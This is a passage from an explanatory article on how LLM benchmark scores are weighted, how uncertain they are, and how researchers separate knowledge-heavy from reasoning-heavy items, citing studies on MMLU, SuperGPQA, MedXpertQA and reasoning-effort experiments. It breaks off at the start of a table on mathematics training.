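B leads the item-weighted average because law makes up 73% of these items, while A leads the field-weighted average because it is better in two of the three fields. The scores tie when law has 41% of the weight, with B ahead above that share and A below it. A law firm and a hospital should not choose by the same average. A buyer that knows roughly how its own work divides between fields can use those shares as the weights.

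*SuperGPQA* averages each model's results in four ways. The results for two old models, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, show how much the choice of average can matter.

| What counts equally | o3-mini (high) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 26,529 questions | 55.22 | 48.16 |
| Each of 285 subfields | 54.94 | 51.38 |
| Each of 72 fields | 52.11 | 51.23 |
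| Each of 13 disciplines | 48.32 | 53.15 |

o3-mini led by 17 points in science, while Claude led by 14 in law, 17 in history and 18 in sociology. Sociology has only 143 questions, about 0.5% of the benchmark, but it counts for one-thirteenth of the average over disciplines.

Every row except the top one gives equal weight to some kind of field, but not all of them have the same winner. A field-weighted average depends on how finely the benchmark's builders divided the fields, so it isn't a neutral correction for uneven item counts. The same is true of MMLU, which has more law items than medical ones. If each of its 57 subjects counts equally, the six medical subjects make up 10.5% of the average and the three law subjects 5.3%.

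### How uncertain each score is

A model's score in a field depends partly on which questions happened to be on the test. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one set of similar questions to another. For items marked right or wrong, it is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a score is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of items the model answered correctly and n is the number of items. With 100 items and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. With 20 items and a score of 50%, it is about 11 points. The score on an unlimited supply of similar questions would usually lie within two standard errors of the measured one, so between 72% and 88% in the first case and between 28% and 72% in the second. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

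The next table applies the formula to MMLU, assuming a score of 80% in every subject, and adds the flaws that Gema and colleagues found.

| Subject | Items | Share of test | Standard error at 80% | Flawed items per 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 10.9% | 1.0 points | 18 |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 6.4% | 1.3 points | 3 |
| Professional accounting | 282 | 2.0% | 2.4 points | 6 |
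| Professional medicine | 272 | 1.9% | 2.4 points | 1 |
| Virology | 166 | 1.2% | 3.1 points | 57 |
| College chemistry | 100 | 0.7% | 4.0 points | 25 |

Law has the smallest standard error, but the formula accounts only for chance variation. Adding more items of the same quality would shrink the standard error further, but 18% of the items would still be flawed. The medicine score is less precise but probably more trustworthy.

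When two models answer the same items, the most useful evidence for comparing them is the items that only one gets right. Suppose models X and Y answer the same 100 items. Both are right on 77 and both are wrong on 12, while only X is right on 8 and only Y is right on 3. X therefore scores 85% and Y 80%. The standard error of the five-point gap is √((0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05²) ÷ 100), or about 3.3 points. It would be about 5.4 points if the models had answered separate sets of 100 items. Even with the smaller standard error, chance could explain X's lead.

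Field-weighted averages tend to be less precise, because small fields count as much as large ones. In the example with law, accounting and medicine, B's item-weighted lead is 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 if the two models' errors are independent. A's field-weighted lead is 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.7. The data would support the claim that B is better on this mix of items, but would not show which model is better when the three fields count equally.

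For tasks that earn partial marks, the standard error is instead the standard deviation of the task scores divided by √n. If the standard deviation within a domain is 15 points, 2.3 tasks give a standard error of about 10 points. In practice, two or three tasks are too few even to estimate the standard deviation.

For a benchmark with many criteria per task, the sample size n used to calculate the standard error should be the number of tasks. If a model meets 65% of 600 criteria spread across 20 tasks in a field, treating each criterion as a separate item gives a standard error of 1.9 points. But if task scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correct standard error is 3.4 points.

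### Which fields are missing

A field missing from a benchmark has zero weight in any average of its scores, and reweighting can't change that. MMLU's only engineering subject is electrical engineering, with 145 items, so its overall score is almost no guide to how well a model can do civil engineers' work. *SuperGPQA* makes a similar criticism of earlier benchmarks, which had little on agriculture, light industry or service occupations.

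Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex-RL*, measured how leaving out a field can change a ranking. They compared nine ways of choosing or weighting practice questions for training that rewards a model for answers a program can check. They applied each method to the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested the results on five mathematics, four logic and three science benchmarks.

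One ranking of the nine methods used all twelve benchmarks and gave mathematics, logic and science equal weight. A second ranking used only the five mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33 (an exact reversal would give −1), and the methods at the top were completely different. Weighting every benchmark equally, or every item equally, gave rankings that correlated at 0.88 with the first one, as long as all twelve benchmarks were included.

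Liang and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the missing logic benchmarks, though the narrower set also left out two of the three science benchmarks. Removing any single benchmark from the full set had far less effect, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.98.

With only nine methods, two unrelated rankings could easily have a correlation of −0.33 by chance, so this is better evidence that the rankings disagreed than that one reliably reversed the other. Only 0.9 points separated the best and worst methods on the narrower set, so some were nearly tied. In the team's larger experiment, with twelve training runs per method, none of the eight methods that select or reweight training answers clearly beat weighting all the answers equally.

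Weighting mattered less here than for o3-mini and Claude, probably because all nine methods started from the same model and because Liang and colleagues compared fairly similar sets of weights. When models have very different strengths, both the weights and the missing fields need checking.

Fields can also be almost absent from part of a benchmark. *SuperGPQA* labels 7,050 of its questions as hard, and 95% of them are in science or engineering. Only three are in history, and education and sociology have one each. o3-mini was strongest in science and engineering, which helps explain why it scored higher on the hard questions (56.2%) than on the easy ones (53.1%).

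### What the table leaves out

A domain-distribution table can show which fields a benchmark covers and how many items each has. But as the MMLU item on logical fallacies showed, you can't tell from a field's name how much knowledge or reasoning its items require, though people often assume you can. Yang and colleagues, for example, treat MMLU's science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) subjects as tests of reasoning and the rest as mainly tests of remembered knowledge. Their technique for learning from examples raised the score of Meta's Llama 2 7B by 3.9% in the STEM subjects and by 2.3% to 2.6% in the other groups, and they conclude that it helps with complex reasoning.

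The labels only weakly support the conclusion, though it may be right. The scientific and technical group includes computer security and college biology, while the humanities group includes formal logic and law questions like the one about the trespassing salesman. Paquin and Jain needed models' answers, not subject counts, to judge what MMLU's total score reflects.

Benchmark builders could make these tables much more informative by adding a few columns. They already know how many questions people submitted in each field and how many the filter and the reviewers removed, so they could report both. They could also add the standard error of each score, the error rate in a checked sample of items, and, where a table counts criteria, the number of separate tasks those criteria come from. For law and tax, the table should name the country whose rules apply. Ratings of how much knowledge and how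 much reasoning each item requires would help most in determining what the score measures.

The calculation rates in *SuperGPQA* come from a column of this kind. The column would be more useful if it came with separate scores for questions that do and don't need calculation. Engineering has about 4,400 questions that need calculation and 3,500 that don't, enough to compare a model's results on the two types within one field. Law has only three that need calculation, so separating reasoning from knowledge there would require a measure that also counts reasoning steps expressed in words.

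## Labelling items as knowledge-heavy or reasoning-heavy

Adding knowledge and reasoning ratings to a domain-distribution table requires rating the individual items. The simplest rating labels an item knowledge-heavy if it is difficult mainly because of the facts it requires, or reasoning-heavy if it is difficult mainly because of the steps a solver must take with those facts. Experts can label each item by hand, or researchers can train a classifier on existing labels to sort new items. Researchers can also have a language model rate each item on several graded scales. All three methods work from the question itself, unlike methods that select items on which longer thinking improves models' answers.

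### Sorting medical questions into two groups

Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) introduced *MedXpertQA*, a benchmark of 4,460 difficult medical exam questions, 2,455 of which have no images. They considered asking experts to label the questions but used GPT-4o instead. They gave it each question with the answer and an expert's explanation, and it labelled the question "Reasoning" or "Understanding". The "Understanding" category includes questions that mainly test knowledge. Experts reviewed the labels of 490 text questions and found 28 wrong, or about 6%.

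Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) used these labels to train a classifier in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*. The paper describes the labels as expert annotations, although GPT-4o produced them. The researchers started with PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, trained it further on about 2,250 labelled questions, and tested it on 100 others, half with each label.

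The classifier agreed with the labels on 81 of the 100 questions. A medical expert who independently labelled the same questions agreed on 79, and a rule based only on the question's word count agreed on 72. Guessing would give about 50. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier scores 0.62, the expert 0.58 and the word-count rule 0.44. With only 100 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the test can't show whether the classifier or the expert was closer to the labels. The classifier's nine-point lead over the word-count rule could also be partly luck.

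The expert disagreed with 21% of the labels, compared with the 6% that Zuo and colleagues' reviewers rejected. The samples had different mixes of questions, which may explain some of the gap. Reviewers may also accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves.

The word count probably did well partly because GPT-4o was instructed to consider "the amount of information provided in the question", so a long patient history counted towards the reasoning label. Thapa and colleagues suggest that reasoning questions need longer descriptions because the solver has more information to combine, which could also be true.

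The classifier mislabels some questions because of their length. One question gives a diabetic woman's medical history, vital signs and blood results, then asks which test would screen her for kidney disease. The classifier labelled it as reasoning, but the expert labelled it as knowledge because the standard test is the same whatever most of those numbers are. Another question describes, in a few short sentences, a boy with bleeding gums and joints whose uncles have the same problem, and asks which clotting factor he lacks. The classifier labelled this one as knowledge, while the expert labelled it as reasoning.

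### Why the reasoning-heavy scores were lower

Thapa and colleagues ran the classifier on 12,609 questions from 11 biomedical benchmarks, and it labelled 32.8% as reasoning-heavy. The share was 97.7% for the study platform MedBullets but 8.5% for MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions. An expert labelled 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA without seeing the classifier's labels, and the expert's labels matched the classifier's on 85. If 15% of the reasoning-heavy labels and 15% of the knowledge-heavy labels were wrong, the true share of reasoning-heavy questions would be about 38%, so the 32.8% is a rough estimate.

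Models usually scored lower on the reasoning-heavy questions. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model trained to reason, got 56.9% of the knowledge-heavy questions right and 44.8% of the reasoning-heavy ones. The results for individual benchmarks suggest that weak reasoning is not the cause, although the overall scores seem to show that it is. The table includes every benchmark with at least 100 questions of each kind.

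| Benchmark | Knowledge-heavy questions | Reasoning-heavy questions | Score on knowledge-heavy (%) | Score on reasoning-heavy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 3,826 | 357 | 58.2 | 63.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 1,356 | 179 | 59.1 | 72.1 |
| MedQA | 440 | 833 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| NEJM | 329 | 274 | 61.7 | 66.4 |
| Lancet | 281 | 131 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| MedXpertQA | 777 | 1,673 | 14.9 | 16.6 |
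| All 11 benchmarks | 8,471 | 4,138 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
| All except MedXpertQA | 7,694 | 2,465 | 61.1 | 64.0 |

Within each of the six benchmarks, the model did at least as well on the reasoning-heavy questions as on the knowledge-heavy ones. The overall gap comes from MedXpertQA, which supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. It is by far the hardest of the six, because its builders kept questions that models had failed and gave each one ten answer options. When MedXpertQA is excluded, the model scores higher on reasoning-heavy questions overall. The gap also reverses for DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, which scores 75.3% on knowledge-heavy and 64.3% on reasoning-heavy questions with MedXpertQA included, and about 79% and 84% without it.

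The reversed gap makes the original gap poor evidence of weak reasoning. It doesn't prove that these models are better at reasoning than at recall, since the remaining reasoning-heavy questions may be easier.

A long case can require more facts as well as more steps, which would be a problem even if every benchmark were equally hard. In one question that the classifier and the expert both called reasoning-heavy, a mechanic repairing a neighbour's tractor becomes short of breath, with sweating, wheezing and small pupils. Choosing the right treatment requires knowing that farm machinery can carry certain pesticides, that these pesticides cause those symptoms, and that doctors treat the poisoning with atropine and pralidoxime. By contrast, a knowledge-heavy question about which element causes a particular livestock disease requires only one fact.

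Requiring more facts can by itself produce a gap almost as large as HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's. In the earlier example, Model B dropped from 56% to 45% when items needed two facts instead of one.

People can find reasoning-heavy questions harder. On MedXpertQA's text questions, medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams got 41.7% of the reasoning questions right and 45.4% of the others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.9% and 37.4%, respectively. A low score on reasoning-heavy questions may therefore reflect how hard those questions are for everyone.

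### Do the two groups behave differently?

If the labels capture a real difference, training on one kind of question should help mainly with that kind. Thapa and colleagues tested this by adding 7,627 hard questions, with worked solutions, to the training data of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding reasoning-heavy questions raised its reasoning-heavy score from 47.1% to 49.1% and left its knowledge-heavy score at 60.5%. Adding knowledge-heavy questions improved neither. This matches the expected pattern, but the two-point gain is barely larger than the statistical uncertainty in the scores. When they instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, the kind of question made almost no difference to the reasoning-heavy score.

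In another experiment, they began each model's answer with a wrong guess and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. They report that most models lost a larger proportion of their score on reasoning-heavy questions, which they take as a sign of brittle reasoning. However, scores on those questions were lower to begin with, so the same loss in points is a larger proportional drop. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B did lose more points on reasoning-heavy questions (9.5, compared with 6.8), but MedReason-8B lost fewer (24.4, compared with 26.8).

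### Eighteen scales instead of two labels

Some items need both specialist knowledge and careful reasoning, so a two-way label can't describe them. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each item on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of applied sciences, natural sciences, formal sciences, social sciences and everyday life. The other two measure how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need to read and complete it. A separate percentage measures how hard the answer is to guess, so a question with four options gets 75%.

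On each scale, level 0 means the item makes no demand of that kind. Higher levels mean greater demands, and the top level, 5+, has no upper limit. For instance, a puzzle about what follows from "all A are B" and several similar statements could be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding minds. Each level has a written description and three example items.

The levels below are illustrative ratings of the house-sale item from the first section, on only some of the scales.

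| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 3 | This scale includes law and business, and the solver must know a specific tax exclusion and its conditions. |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | The solver must know what it means to buy, live in and sell a house. |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 0 | The item involves none. |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | The solver must find the five-year window and check the ownership and residence conditions against it. |
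| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | The solver must count 27 months and subtract twice. |
| Understanding minds | 0 | The seller's beliefs and intentions don't matter. |

With a two-way label, this item would have to be either knowledge-heavy or reasoning-heavy, although it is at level 3 for both. On the scales, printing the tax rule above the question might lower the applied-science level to 1, while the levels for logical and quantitative reasoning would stay the same.

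Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings the group agreed on. GPT-4o's ratings also helped predict which items a model would get right, even on benchmarks not used to train the prediction method, which is further evidence that the ratings measure something real.

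The ratings showed that many benchmarks test more than their builders say they do. A set of Chinese civil service exam questions, described as a test of logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on almost every other scale. The reasoning part of LiveBench had a similar problem. In several tests of reasoning about time, the items were so similar in difficulty that they would be poor at distinguishing a good model from a very good one. MMLU-Pro covered a wide range of levels on many scales, which makes its individual items more informative but its overall score hard to interpret.

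Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it gets half the items right. They leave out any item that has a higher level on another scale, so that a question isn't counted as a test of chemistry knowledge when its main difficulty is the logic. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, based on 3,785 items. The method assumes that level 4 on a knowledge scale is comparable to level 4 on a reasoning scale, which is hard to check because the two scales describe different things.

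The time scale is particularly useful here because it rates an item's length separately from its other demands. But in these benchmarks, items that take longer also tend to rate higher on most of the other scales, so length still has to be checked. Some of the ability scales also overlap. For example, ratings for forming new concepts correlate strongly with ratings for logical reasoning.

### Looking inside the model

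One can also look for signs of recall and reasoning in a model's internal activity. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* compares 24 benchmarks this way. It first labels each benchmark as mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning, based on the benchmark's design, and then looks for internal signals that match the labels.

Researchers fed benchmark questions to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured what share of the values in each layer was close to zero. They could arrange the benchmarks along a continuum this way, but it didn't separate knowledge from reasoning. The mathematics benchmarks were in the middle, and the low end included both knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Adding the word "Answer:" to the end of every question changed much of the order. With or without the added word, the differences between the knowledge and reasoning groups in the model's early layers were not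 statistically significant.

A more promising test checked whether a simple classifier could predict the correct option from the model's internal state before the model began to answer. The idea is that a model may retrieve a fact straight away but has to work out the answer to a reasoning question as it writes. The test covered three models, two knowledge benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. For two of the models, the classifier did little better on the reasoning benchmarks than always choosing the most common answer.

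The results for Qwen were less clear. The classifier beat that baseline by 69 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, but by only 22 on a biomedical benchmark, which is much closer to its margins of 18 and 11 on the reasoning benchmarks. Differences in difficulty may also matter, since a model can find the answer to an easy question early whether or not the question was meant to test reasoning.

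Even when a label accurately describes what an item was designed to require, a model may solve the item another way. In another test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which became the correct answer. Most models did substantially worse on SciQ and on MathQA, which is one of the reasoning benchmarks. Some of their earlier success on the mathematics questions had evidently depended on seeing the right answer among the options. Asking for step-by-step work reduced the drop for some models but didn't eliminate it.

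### Why researchers label the same questions differently

Researchers also disagree about MMLU. Yang and colleagues treated only its scientific and technical subjects as tests of reasoning, which grouped law and accounting with recall subjects. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) call MMLU a test of world knowledge in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, but also say that many of its questions need logical or mathematical reasoning.

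One study tested how much models relied on memorised text by searching the training data for documents that contained both a phrase from a question and a related phrase from its answer. It then measured how closely the models' predictions followed the frequency of these pairs. The link was strongest for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and weaker for MMLU. Larger models improved on TriviaQA partly by memorising more, while memorisation explained less of their improvement on MMLU. Even the larger models were small, and some models did worse than guessing on parts of MMLU, so these results may not apply to stronger models.

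Wang and colleagues' findings can be reconciled with Paquin and Jain's conclusion that MMLU's total score mainly reflects factual retrieval, because MMLU requires a lot of reasoning compared with trivia questions but not compared with a mathematics exam. A label of knowledge-heavy or reasoning-heavy often depends on what the researcher compares the item with, which is one reason to prefer scales with a written description of each level.

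Raters can also disagree about where a fact ends and a reasoning step begins. In the MMLU question about the injured salesman, one rater might treat the legal rule as the whole answer, while another might count the warning sign as a separate step. The label can also depend on the solver, since one engineer may recall the bending-moment formula while another has to derive it.

Raters need instructions that specify what kind of solver to imagine, such as a newly qualified lawyer, and whether applying a familiar rule to new facts counts as a reasoning step.

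### How to check a set of labels

The most basic check is to have a second person label a random sample without seeing the existing labels. The raw agreement rate can mislead when most items are of one kind. If 90 out of 100 accounting items are knowledge-heavy, a classifier that calls every item knowledge-heavy is right 90% of the time while finding no reasoning-heavy items, and its chance-corrected agreement is zero. Reporting chance-corrected agreement and the error rate for each label is therefore more informative.

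The tester should next check how well word count alone predicts the labels, by choosing a cutoff on half of the items and trying it on the rest. If a more complicated classifier does hardly any better, it may have learned little more than length. The tester should also compare knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy items of similar length within the same benchmark. If the model still scores lower on the reasoning-heavy ones, neither length nor a single unusually hard benchmark can explain the gap.

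Random labelling errors tend to shrink the measured gap between the two groups. If 15% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, a true gap of 20 points will look like 14. Errors that depend on question length, such as calling every long question reasoning-heavy, can create a gap where none exists.

Finally, a classifier needs testing in a field it didn't see in training. The 85% agreement that Thapa and colleagues found outside MedXpertQA came from other biomedical benchmarks, so it is not evidence that the classifier would work in law or engineering. The classifier may not even work equally well across biomedicine. It marked only 15 of 390 biology and health questions from GPQA as reasoning-heavy. The rest may depend on recall, or a classifier trained on exam cases may miss reasoning about, for example, a genetics experiment.

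In law, the opposite mistake is more likely. Many of MMLU's professional law questions begin with a story like the salesman's, and a classifier that associates long cases with reasoning might label nearly all of them reasoning-heavy. Before comparing a model's reasoning in law and medicine, a tester should have lawyers label a random sample of the law items. If replacing the classifier's labels with the lawyers' changes the gap between knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy scores a lot, the classifier is not reliable enough for the comparison.

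## Adding reasoning and seeing which fields improve

Besides labeling the items in a benchmark, researchers can let a model reason more while keeping its knowledge as fixed as possible, and see which fields improve. If the model's engineering score rises by 20 points while its law score stays the same, the engineering items probably depend more on reasoning, or at least on the kind of reasoning this model can do.

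Researchers can add reasoning in two ways. In the first, they have the same model answer questions with and without a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. Thinking for longer doesn't teach the model new facts. In the second, they train a model further on problems from one field, usually mathematics or programming, and test it on others. Mathematics problems contain almost no law or medicine, so higher scores in those fields after training are unlikely to come from new knowledge.

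For the first version, a tester runs every item once with reasoning and once without, then subtracts the score without reasoning from the score with it. Counting the changes in each direction also helps. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 law items right when it answers at once. With reasoning, it corrects 12 of its 40 wrong answers but also changes 12 right answers to wrong ones. The gain is zero, even though 24 answers changed.

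### Fast and slow answers on MMLU

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, ran this test on MMLU with 15 open models, all now old. For the fast answer, they told the models to output only a single letter. For the slow answer, they told most of the models to explore the question at length, check their steps and then give a solution. The table shows some results for two of Alibaba's Qwen models, as percentages of items answered correctly.

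| MMLU subject | Items | Qwen 14B, fast | Qwen 14B, slow | Qwen 32B, fast | Qwen 32B, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 100 | 53 | 80 | 67 | 83 |
| Elementary mathematics | 378 | 79 | 96 | 88 | 96 |
| College physics | 102 | 57 | 82 | 70 | 86 |
| Professional accounting | 282 | 64 | 73 | 65 | 76 |
| Formal logic | 126 | 61 | 67 | 70 | 73 |
| Logical fallacies | 163 | 88 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
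| Professional medicine | 272 | 84 | 84 | 88 | 88 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 82 | 81 | 86 | 83 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 54 | 54 | 60 | 58 |

The model names in this table differ from those in the paper, which heads the first pair of columns "Qwen 32B" and the second "QwQ 32B". Those headings are probably off by one place. Weighted by subject size, the fast scores in the first pair average about 75%, which matches the paper's overall figure for the 14-billion-parameter model (75.2%) rather than the 32-billion one (79.5%). The fast scores in the second pair also match the overall figure for Qwen 32B. The pattern is the same for both models.

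The 27-point gain in college mathematics is far too large to be luck, even with only 100 items. The one-point drop in clinical knowledge amounts to about three items. Across all 15 models, thinking raised scores by an average of 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics, and 0.5 in biology and medicine. It lowered them by 0.9 points in law and 3.0 in political science. For every model, mathematics was among the three fields with the largest gains.

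Reasoning improves accounting scores in a way that is closer to physics than to law, although people often class accounting as a recall subject. Yang and colleagues grouped it with marketing and management, where reasoning hardly helped, so the field's average gain was only 2.3 points. Engineering scores fell by 0.2 points on average, which is surprising for a subject full of calculation. But the field consists of 145 electrical engineering items and 100 computer security items, so the result can't be generalized to structural engineering or to items like the beam problem.

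Thinking helped both models with formal logic but not with logical fallacies. This fits the earlier example of a fallacies item that largely tests the definition of a Latin term.

A small or negative gain can come from the model as well as from the items. With reasoning, the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, changed wrong answers to right ones on 13.8% of all MMLU items and right answers to wrong ones on 17.7%. Llama 1B got more than half of its initially right answers wrong after reasoning, compared with 7.2% for Llama 70B. Llama 1B scored only 35% without reasoning, so many of those right answers were probably lucky guesses that any second attempt would have lost.

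Yang and colleagues oversimplify when they treat the fast score as a measure of knowledge and the gain as a measure of reasoning, because the fast score also includes some reasoning. Qwen 14B got 79% of elementary mathematics right when answering with a single letter, and many of those items need arithmetic. Unless it had memorised the answers, it must have done some of the working without writing it down. The gain therefore measures only what writing out the steps adds.

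### Harder items and stronger models

Wang and colleagues used the same comparison in 2024 to argue that their benchmark, MMLU-Pro, tests reasoning. They reported that a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from 53.5% to 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, but only from 87.2% to 88.7% on the original MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo gained 15.3 points on MMLU-Pro and lost 0.2 on MMLU.

Some of that contrast comes from how much room each benchmark left for improvement. GPT-4o had only 12.8 points left to gain on MMLU, and Gema and colleagues' estimate of MMLU's error rate suggests that flawed questions account for a good part of them. Comparing the share of errors removed is fairer, but the difference is still large. Thinking removed 12% of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro.

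But the 19-point gain is an average over 14 fields, and their items came from different sources. The law, health, history and philosophy items all came from the original MMLU, while 93% of the engineering items came from a website of worked science problems. The new science and engineering problems may have produced most of the gain, so the average is not evidence that MMLU-Pro's law items test reasoning.

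Newer models still benefit from thinking. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 11 models at several levels of thinking on original problems that need little specialist knowledge. More thinking helped, but with diminishing returns. With thinking switched off, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored lower than it did at a medium level, by about a third of the distance between the top and bottom of the leaderboard. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain much of that drop, because the problems need so few specialist facts.

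The American law school admission test shows the effect of thinking in law more clearly, because it requires no legal knowledge. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared models with thinking on and off over 1,037 questions. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's leading model in mid-2025, gained 3.9 points in logical reasoning and 0.2 in reading comprehension. It had little room to improve in reading, since on a separate test of 77 questions it got 96.3% of the reading questions right without thinking. The logic gain is a reason not to take the flat MMLU law scores as proof that thinking is useless for lawyers' problems, since the MMLU questions also require knowledge of American legal rules.

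In *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, more reasoning effort improved the scores of OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models on nearly every dataset. The exceptions were PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, and a test in which the right option is "none of the above".

The gain from reasoning can also change within one field when the model's training changes. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.85 points higher with thinking than without on HealthBench Hard, a set of health conversations graded against doctors' criteria. After medical training, which produced separate thinking and non-thinking versions, the gap grew to 9.61 points. On four multiple-choice medical tests, however, the non-thinking version improved more than the thinking version. A tester who used only those tests would have concluded that medical training made thinking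 less useful.

Newer models also make the fast condition harder to enforce. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models often keep thinking when told not to. On MMLU, the four models it compared by subject area followed this instruction least often in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Thinking in the fast condition would make the measured gain too small, especially in those subjects. Testers should check the content or length of the output in both conditions before subtracting the scores.

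### Selecting the items that need more thinking

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, used the comparison to choose items. They began with SciReas, a suite of 15,567 items from ten science benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. To build it, they inspected samples from 111 parts of these benchmarks and kept the 75 parts that seemed to need both domain knowledge and several steps of reasoning.

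They then ran OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on the whole suite at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model thinks before it answers. They put an item into a smaller set, SciReas-Pro, if at least one model got it wrong at low effort and right at high effort. This left 1,260 items, about 8% of the suite.

GPT-5, which was not used in the selection, scored 3.01 points higher at high effort than at low effort on the full suite and 12.22 points higher on SciReas-Pro. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap was 0.35 points on the full suite and 2.30 on SciReas-Pro.

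The selection is partly circular, because Li and colleagues chose items on which extra thinking had helped and then found that extra thinking helps on them. The GPT-5 result shows that the benefit carries over to another model. But the 12.22-point gap doesn't measure how much science depends on reasoning, since the method excluded items where thinking made no difference. Harder items also leave more room for a gain, so items chosen only because o3-mini failed them at low effort might also widen GPT-5's gap somewhat.

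Some unsuitable items get selected by luck. Suppose extra thinking made no difference, and a model had a 70% chance of solving each of 1,000 items at both low and high effort. It would still fail at low effort and succeed at high effort on about 210 of them (0.3 × 0.7 × 1,000). Running each setting several times and keeping only the items with a consistent difference would remove most of these. However, selecting items by luck alone wouldn't produce a gap for GPT-5.

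Li and colleagues also checked whether the failures at low effort came from missing facts. They reviewed only 80 cases themselves and attributed 90% to insufficient reasoning. A language model acting as judge gave the same explanation 91% of the time, but its instructions described the questions as "reasoning-intensive" and labelled the wrong answer as the work of a low-reasoning model, which could easily have influenced its verdict. In a better-designed check, the judge compared one item from SciReas-Pro with one from the rest of the suite, without knowing which was which. It chose the SciReas-Pro item as requiring more reasoning 71% of the time.

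The researchers made a second version of the set by repeating the selection with Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode on and off, and got 3,208 items. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4's scores at low and high effort differed by 1.8 points on the full suite and 7.2 points on these items. This is evidence that the method doesn't depend on OpenAI's models.

The method favours quantitative reasoning. A simple rule that looks for numbers in the question classifies 93% of SciReas-Pro items as involving mathematics, compared with 64% of items in the full suite. Applying the same method to a benchmark that includes law and history would probably discard most of the items in those fields. The remaining items would test quantitative reasoning, even if the benchmark were still described as broader.

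The benchmarks that improve most with added reasoning also differ between models. Among the ten benchmarks in SciReas, o3-mini gained the most on SciBench, a set of college science problems, where its score rose from 46.0% to 66.3%. GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points there because it already scored 70.4% with low reasoning effort. Its largest gain was 7.8 points, on laboratory biology tasks, where o3-mini gained 2.3. A ranking of fields by gain is therefore worth repeating with a few models of different strength.

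### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

In the second version of the test, researchers train a model to reason in one field and check whether it improves in others. They can use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own solutions when the final answer is right.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a thinking model's solutions. They used each method to train Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems only, then tested it on four mathematics benchmarks and eight others. Both methods raised the mathematics average by more than 20 points. Reinforcement learning also improved the model's results on all eight other benchmarks. Fine-tuning made it worse at programming, medical exam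 questions and following instructions, but much better at GPQA and planning tasks.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reported less encouraging results for reinforcement learning. They compared 18 published models with their versions before that training, on 16 benchmarks that included law, finance and medicine. The models trained on mathematics or code gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 on the benchmarks that rely on knowledge. Because the published models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy fields. The mathematics and code copies both got worse at the knowledge-heavy tests.

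In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Li and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning on several hundred thousand DeepSeek-R1 solutions to problems in mathematics, science or both. The table shows the effects of mathematics training, measured in points.

| Study | Starting model | Method | Change in mathematics | Change elsewhere |
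|---|---|---|---|---|
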